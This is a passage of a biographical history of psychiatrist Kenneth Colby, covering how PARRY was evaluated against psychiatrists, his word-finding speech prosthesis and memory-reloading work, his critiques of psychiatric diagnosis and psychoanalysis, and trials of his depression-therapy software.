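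The computer scientists therefore scored the 48 per cent that popular accounts attribute to the psychiatrists. Both groups did about as well as chance, so the difference between their scores hardly matters statistically.

The two published transcripts show why the choice was hard. The real patient says that the Hell's Angels have a contract out for his death and that he wants a war with guns and knives. The program complains that people stare at it and that there is crooked gambling at the racetrack. When the doctor asks about other worries, the program repeats itself in a way that reads like irritation: "I thought I told you people get on my nerves."

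The samples were small, however. With 41 answers, the share of all psychiatrists who could pick out the patient could plausibly have been anywhere from about 36 to 66 per cent. If the true share was near the top of that range, many psychiatrists could see a difference. More than half of the psychiatrists never answered, and those who did may not have been typical. Colby and Hilf had good evidence that the program was hard to identify from a short transcript, but they went too far in concluding that experts could not do it.

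### Whether PARRY passed the Turing test

People sometimes call PARRY the first program to pass the Turing test. In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Colby and Abelson based their design on this test but divided the interrogator's job between two groups. The interviewers asked the questions, but Colby and Hilf didn't tell them that a machine was involved, so that they would not ask irrelevant questions. The judges knew about the machine but could only read interviews that others had conducted.

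PARRY had a fair amount of information about bookmakers and hospitals but very little about anything else, so an interrogator could have exposed it by asking irrelevant questions. Colby and Hilf accepted this. They wrote that the ideal judges would know both psychiatry and computing and would conduct the interviews themselves. They said the 1971 program would fail such a test, so by their own account it had not passed Turing's.

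In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby (1975) called Turing's question "not a stringent test", because nobody had worked out what distinguishes human behaviour over a teletype and people will accept almost anything as human. He was right, especially where the test involves a paranoid patient, whom psychiatrists expect to be evasive and odd. His criticism also weakens his own 1972 mailing, in which he had asked judges the same question.

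Colby preferred to have judges rate separate qualities on a scale from 0 to 9. Such ratings can show where a program falls short and whether a new version is better. For language understanding, the patients scored 7.42, an early version of PARRY 5.25 and its successor 5.48. The improvement was statistically significant, but it closed only about a tenth of the gap.

Colby returned to the subject around 1980 in a paper with Heiser, Faught and Parkison. The title is a question about whether psychiatrists can distinguish a simulation of paranoia from the real thing, and the subtitle refers to the limitations of Turing-like tests as a measure of how good a simulation is.

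Colby's group made PARRY available over the ARPA network, the forerunner of the internet, and by 1975 people had held thousands of interviews with its various versions. Colby thought that medical students could practise on it before they met patients and learn which remarks make a patient end the interview. In 1973 the network engineer Vinton Cerf published a conversation between PARRY and DOCTOR in the computing magazine *Datamation* as "Parry encounters the doctor". The conversation is funny, but it didn't test either program because no human interviewer or judge took part.

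### Canned replies and hidden mechanisms

Most of PARRY's sentences came from lists that its programmers had written. One criticism that Colby called weighty and set out to answer was that these sentences were so typically paranoid that they could have produced the diagnosis by themselves. The theory of humiliation would then be "excess baggage".

Colby replied that a program still needs rules to pick the right sentence, and he supported this with an experiment. His group made a version that chose its replies at random from the list, and psychiatrists rated it for thought disorder on the same 0 to 9 scale. It scored 5.94, against 3.78 for PARRY and 2.99 for real patients. The rules did make a difference, but many of them simply matched answers to questions, which the random program also couldn't do. A fairer comparison would have been with a program that matched replies to questions sensibly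 but had no rules for fear, anger or mistrust. If psychiatrists had rated that version as less like the patients than PARRY, this would have been some evidence that the emotional rules mattered.

Another criticism was that PARRY might behave like a paranoid patient without having the same mechanism. Colby agreed, calling this a truism. He argued that because nobody can observe the mechanism in a patient, a scientist has to propose an analogy and make it more plausible with further tests. He added that anyone who rejected PARRY had to accept a rival theory or wait, and that waiting did nothing for patients who needed help.

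This is a reasonable defence of building models, but it gives up some of what the group had hoped for in 1971. In a paper that year, Colby and colleagues compared their work to synthesising a hormone, which they said demonstrates that the chemist understands the natural substance. But a chemist can check that the two molecules have the same structure, while Colby could compare only what came out of the teletype. Elsewhere in the paper, the group was more cautious and wrote that a successful simulation would not establish any one of the hypotheses in it.

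In 1981 Colby presented his model in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints articles together with other researchers' comments. Carbonell (1981) commented from the standpoint of artificial intelligence in *Issues in computer modeling of cognitive phenomena*, and philosophers and psychologists also commented. Three of the commentators cited the philosopher John Searle, who had recently argued that a program can manipulate symbols without understanding anything. His argument is less damaging to Colby than to someone who claims to have built a mind, because Colby had always called PARRY an imitation.

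Three commentators also cited David Rosenhan's 1973 report that healthy volunteers had got into psychiatric hospitals by saying they heard voices, and that the staff had not noticed they were well. If psychiatrists can be that wrong about a person in front of them, their verdict on a transcript is a weak test of a model. One of the three also cited studies of amphetamine psychosis, which pose a problem for the humiliation theory because they suggest that a drug can produce paranoid thinking in people who may have no particular shame to avoid. Colby had conceded in 1975 that if a disorder came from the brain's "hardware", his kind of model might be of little use in treating it.

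His best answer to all of this was a prediction that patients who learn to tolerate humiliation should become less paranoid, because in his theory paranoid thinking wards off humiliation. Therapists already used gradual exposure to reduce anxiety, and Colby suggested that they try something similar for paranoia. But Faught noted that a therapist has to bring up the beliefs that make the patient ashamed, and that doing so sets off the paranoid reaction, as it does under PARRY's own rules.

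## UCLA, speech aids and a therapy program for sale, 1974–2001

In early 1974 Colby was still at Stanford on a federal award, working far from any patients. On 15 March he wrote to Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist and Nobel laureate at the university, to ask for time on SUMEX, a computer at the medical school (Colby, 1974). The artificial intelligence laboratory's computer had so many users that his group of ten to twelve had trouble getting work done. The laboratory was also six miles from the medical school, which made it almost impossible for medical students and trainee psychiatrists to join the group. Besides PARRY, the group was studying diagnostic interviews and a technique for encouraging language in autistic children who did not speak. The work with children had recently won an award for schizophrenia research, a field in which many psychiatrists still included autism.

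Later that year Louis Jolyon West, who chaired the psychiatry department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and directed its Neuropsychiatric Institute, invited Colby to come as professor of psychiatry. The move was a promotion for Colby, who had been a senior research associate at Stanford. It also brought him into an institute full of psychiatrists and patients, which, judging by his letter to Lederberg, may have mattered to him as much as the title. According to Spar and McGuire, he gained a joint professorship in computer science a few years later.

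### Finding a lost word

A stroke can leave someone able to picture a steak but unable to say the word. Doctors call this difficulty finding words anomia, and the loss of language after brain damage aphasia. In the 1970s Colby began to build what he called an intelligent speech prosthesis, a portable computer with a voice synthesizer. Users operated it by pressing keys or, with special glasses, by moving their eyes.

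People with anomia often know something about the word they cannot find. Some can give its first letter or tap out the number of syllables, and others say a related word instead. *A Word-Finding Algorithm with a Dynamic Lexical-Semantic Memory for Patients with Anomia* (Colby, Christinaz and colleagues, 1980) described a program that used these clues. The program started with about 1,800 words in 15 topic areas, and it linked words within each topic to others that people associate with them.

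The program asked for the topic, the first letter, the last letter, any letters in the middle, and a word that "goes with" the missing one. For "steak", a patient might answer food, S, K, A and meat. The program then went through the following steps:

- It looked under food for words linked to "meat" that fitted the letters. If "steak" was there, it displayed the word with a number and spoke it aloud. The patient entered the number, and the machine put the word into the sentence.
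- If that failed, it ignored "meat" and tried every food word that fitted the letters.
- If that failed too, it ignored the topic and searched the whole vocabulary. It might then find "steak" under animals, next to "cow".
- If it still found nothing, the word was not in the vocabulary and the search ended.

Whenever the patient accepted a word that was not on the expected list, the program added it. "Steak" would then be linked to "meat", and with repeated use it would rise to the top of the list.

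Associations vary widely from person to person. When researchers asked 1,000 college students what word went with "table", 691 said "chair", but the others gave 32 different answers, including "cards" and "tennis". A relative, friend or speech therapist therefore talked with each patient to collect personal associations and missing words for the program.

Colby had faced a similar search problem in 1969, when his belief program had to find the few relevant beliefs among a great many. In this program, the computer could search everything in a few seconds, but patients took too long to read a long list of candidates, so it offered twenty at most. It needed at least two or three clues to be useful. Three of its five questions were about spelling, which would not suit everyone with brain damage. With some patients, the group asked for the topic and the associated word first, and asked about the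 letters only if those were not enough.

This program was much easier to judge than PARRY. It didn't require a panel of psychiatrists, because the patient knew at once whether the word on the screen was the right one. In 1980, Colby and his colleagues were still testing the program with patients from a hospital in Northridge, California. They gave no success rates but promised the results in a later report.

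The Los Angeles Times obituary describes a woman who had had two strokes and took the machine to restaurants and the supermarket, where it spoke aloud what she wanted to buy. It weighed 30 pounds, so it had to be moved in a shopping cart, and its parts cost up to $10,000. According to the obituary, strokes impaired the speech of more than 500,000 people a year, but very few of them could have managed or afforded the machine. Colby himself told the newspaper in 1978 that without further development his invention would remain a "laboratory curiosity".

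The National Science Foundation paid for the research on finding words, but Colby failed to get money from the National Institutes of Health or anyone else to turn the working experiment into something small enough for a patient to carry. Spar and McGuire recall that the system eventually ran on a very early notebook computer built at UCLA. This suggests the group got further in shrinking it than the obituary implies, but the prosthesis never seems to have become a product.

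### A man who had lost his past

Another stroke patient could still use language and remember what had happened since his stroke, but he had large gaps in his memory from before it. Years earlier he had received a high award, but he could no longer recall the ceremony or what the award was for. He asked Colby for help.

*Reloading a Human Memory* (Colby 1985) describes the man's treatment. It appeared in *AI Magazine* on 15 December 1985, though later accounts sometimes date it to 1984 or 1986. Colby admitted that the treatment was technically simple. He turned material from diaries, letters, newspapers, the man's wife and his friends into short stories on diskettes. At home, the man called up the stories by key word, read them aloud and practised remembering them. When he could not remember a story, Colby changed its key words or slightly reworded it. Colby hoped that the stories would give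 the man something to talk about and perhaps open a new route to his own memories. The article is about ethics, so Colby did not report whether they did.

Colby added an invented ending in which the professor has murdered a rival and works the details into the stories. The patient reads about the unsolved case in a newspaper, concludes that he must be the killer, and goes to prison. Colby thought nobody would be fooled this way, but he wanted readers to ask whom they could trust not to plant false memories.

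Colby warned his colleagues that the public would want to monitor, regulate and even restrict their work. People would ask whether AI researchers should be doing some things at all, and he thought researchers should be ready to debate the question openly. He expected regulation, but he hoped to avoid "federal watchdog agencies" and thought colleagues should do the ethical monitoring. As a warning he cited the controversy over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, where he believed that predictions of disaster had come entirely from ignorance. The example is awkward for him because leading molecular biologists had themselves called for a pause in some of those experiments in 1974, which was a kind of control by colleagues.

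Colby's own fable also counts against his remedy. Colleagues would not have seen the diskettes exchanged each week. Colby left the final judgement to the participants in each case, but this patient could not check the stories against his memory, which was why he needed them. Somebody else would have had to check the diskettes against the diaries, perhaps the man's wife or the kind of outside inspector Colby hoped to avoid.

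### Doubts about diagnosis and psychoanalysis

In the same article Colby wrote that the public trusts scientists to rely on evidence that others can examine. In the 1980s he wrote two books arguing that his own profession did badly by that standard.

He published *The Fundamental Crisis in Psychiatry* in 1983 with James Spar, a UCLA psychiatrist who later wrote the university's memorial to him with McGuire. The book is about the unreliability of psychiatric diagnosis. Diagnosis is reliable if psychiatrists who examine the same patient usually agree. When they don't, both treatment and research suffer. If a clinic reports that a drug helps people with schizophrenia, the report is of limited use to another clinic that would have diagnosed half of those people differently.

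The complaint was an old one for Colby, who had chosen paranoia for PARRY partly because psychiatrists agreed on it unusually well. Others shared it, and in 1980 the American Psychiatric Association had published a new diagnostic manual with explicit lists of symptoms, largely to make psychiatrists more consistent. Better agreement would have solved only part of the problem, since doctors can agree and still be wrong, as they were about Rosenhan's healthy volunteers.

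Five years later Colby turned to psychoanalysis with Robert Stoller, a UCLA psychoanalyst known for his studies of gender identity. In *Cognitive Science and Psychoanalysis*, Colby and Stoller (1988) argued that critics, who usually asked whether an analyst's findings supported Freud's theory, should first have asked whether what the analyst reported had happened. They called psychoanalytic evidence hearsay twice over, because the patient gives the analyst a version of an experience and the analyst gives colleagues a version of what the patient said.

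Colby and Stoller's main example of a critic who had been too kind was the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, who had argued that what patients say on the couch is weak evidence because the analyst's suggestions may have contaminated it. They replied that nobody outside the room could know what the patient had said, so there was not yet any evidence to call contaminated. In their view, analysis could not produce observations that others could inspect and agree on.

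This is too strong if it means that nobody can inspect a session. A tape recording preserves what both people say, and Miller had used recordings of therapy in 1980. But a recording cannot confirm the patient's account of childhood or of recent events, so that account remains hearsay. The argument is a good one against the ordinary case report, which is written from memory or from brief notes. It also applies to some of Colby's own work, including the brief notes he had recommended in the *Primer* and the neurosis program, which he had based on a patient in analysis.

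The passage about "facts, fabulations, and fictives" that Spar and McGuire quote probably comes from this 1988 book, although some accounts of Colby's life attribute it to the 1983 one. The passage is about reports of treatment sessions, and whether anyone can tell how they relate to what took place. That argument appears almost word for word in the 1988 book, whereas the 1983 book dealt with diagnosis. The wording may not be Colby's. He and Stoller initialed the sections that each had written, and Stoller's initials are on the introduction, which includes the remark about hearsay. But each of them edited every word of the other's, so Colby at least approved of the wording.

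Neither man wanted to throw psychoanalysis away. They wrote that it was not "a totally dead duck" and expected its better ideas to survive under another name. Researchers would build what was useful in it into computer models of particular mental processes, which they could test and improve, and would drop the rest.

### *Overcoming Depression*

When Colby returned to computer therapy, he chose cognitive therapy, which teaches patients to notice and correct distorted thoughts. It suited a computer because much of the treatment consists of explanation and exercises. It had also done well in controlled trials. Julian Simon's *Tests of the Efficacy of Therapy* (1993), a draft appendix to his self-help book *Good Mood*, contrasts this record with that of psychoanalysis and cites Colby and Stoller on how hard psychoanalysis is to test.

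Colby and his son Peter, a programmer, wrote *Overcoming Depression*, a therapy program that combined a text tutorial with a free-form conversation in which users typed whatever they liked and the program replied. It ran on an ordinary personal computer and cost $200. The Los Angeles Times reported that it sold thousands of copies and that Veterans Affairs, the Navy and the health insurer Kaiser Permanente used it. The Colbys later renamed it the Good Mood Program and lowered the price to $99.

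The new name presumably came from Simon, an economist, who offered the program along with his book. He wrote that the program was based on his own version of cognitive therapy, in which depression comes from habitually comparing oneself with some standard and falling short. Simon thought a study of how far depressed people really think this way would be easy and cheap, but he had only proposed one. There was good evidence for cognitive therapy in general, but his account of depression still needed some.

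Colby described the conversational part in a 1999 chapter, *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program*. He began by saying that he was not a linguist of any kind, only a psychiatrist who wanted to use computer programs for psychotherapy, and he quoted Socrates on curing the soul with "fair words". The chapter's terms include semantic categories and semantic patterns, which suggests that the program sorted words by meaning and compared the result with stored patterns, much as later versions of PARRY had done.

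This method works well when the user types something the programmers expected. When asked how it would help, the program responded that its job was to help you learn to help yourself. In 1990 Lawrence Magid, a syndicated computer columnist, tried a less predictable statement. He typed that he thought he would feel better if he were thin, and the program responded, "Why are you thin?" It had apparently detected the words about being thin but missed the "if". Magid wrote that the replies were likely to drive anyone crazy who wasn't already.

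Colby answered that users even liked the mistakes. He said a patient is normally under the doctor's control but can laugh at a computer. He called a good therapy program the "ultimate self-help book" and said it was no worse than the old-fashioned analyst who hardly spoke except to announce that the hour was over. On another occasion he said that a computer does not burn out, look down on patients or try to have sex with them. These are fair points about bad therapists, but his defence of mistakes holds only for harmless ones. A depressed person may well laugh at a silly question about being thin, but a silly reply to a remark about suicide could be dangerous, and a customer at home might have nobody nearby to notice.

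Bowers and colleagues tested *Overcoming Depression* in a randomised trial in 1993, with 22 patients hospitalised in the United States for major depression. Some used the program, some had cognitive therapy with a therapist, and the rest had only the hospital's usual treatment. Patients with a therapist improved more than those using the program on both measures of depression (p < 0.05 on the patients' own ratings and p < 0.005 on the Hamilton scale, which an interviewer rates). Patients using the program did no better than those who had only the usual treatment. Three people dropped out after learning that they would get the computer.

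With about seven patients in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested the program on people who were ill enough to be in hospital and were already getting care there. Colby intended it for people who weren't getting professional help. He said that about 90 per cent of people with mental illness never sought such help, because of the cost or the stigma, and that their alternative was usually nothing, an argument close to his earlier reply to Weizenbaum. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of *Overcoming Depression* with such people, although it was on sale to them for more than a decade.

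Another program had better results with less severe depression. Selmi and colleagues (1990), in *Computer-administered cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression*, randomly assigned 36 volunteers to six sessions with a computer, to similar treatment by a therapist, or to a waiting list. Two months after treatment, both treated groups had improved significantly more than the waiting-list group and did not differ significantly from each other. Simon cited this study in support of computer therapy when he introduced Colby's program, but it was a trial of different software. He also called Colby's the first program to do cognitive therapy in natural language, which implies that Selmi's patients got better without free conversation. Patients may therefore have needed the conversation, which interested Colby most, less than any other part of *Overcoming Depression*.

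Programs that can hold such a conversation have since done better. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues reported a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot from Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depressed users' scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 2.6 points for those on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations for safety, and the trial did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist.

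### Retirement and death

Colby retired from UCLA in about 1990 and went into business with his family. Spar and McGuire date the company to 1989 and call it Malibu Artificial Intelligence Works. The newspaper obituary and a catalogue entry by the footage archive Oddball Films both have "Artifactual" instead of "Artificial", which is more likely to be right because two people are unlikely to have written such an odd word by mistake. The company's second program, PC Guru, let users converse with it about personal relationships. It probably grew out of GURU, a conversational program that Colby, his son and Stoller had described in a philosophy journal in 1990.

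He still expected therapists to adopt such programs, predicting that as insurers cut their fees, many would use computers to see several patients an hour instead of one. This forecast was far more modest than his 1966 one. His own product aged quickly. *Overcome Depression* (2002), a post on the web forum MetaFilter, quotes the maker's description of it as an MS-DOS program. MS-DOS was by then obsolete for most home users, and a reader made fun of the program.

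Colby was also a strong chess player. He wrote *Secrets of a Grandpatzer* (1979), a guide to beating most people and computers at chess, which was still a realistic goal at the time. He died at his home in Malibu on 20 April 2001, aged 81. Maxine, his wife of 43 years, survived him, as did Peter, their daughter Erin and two grandsons.
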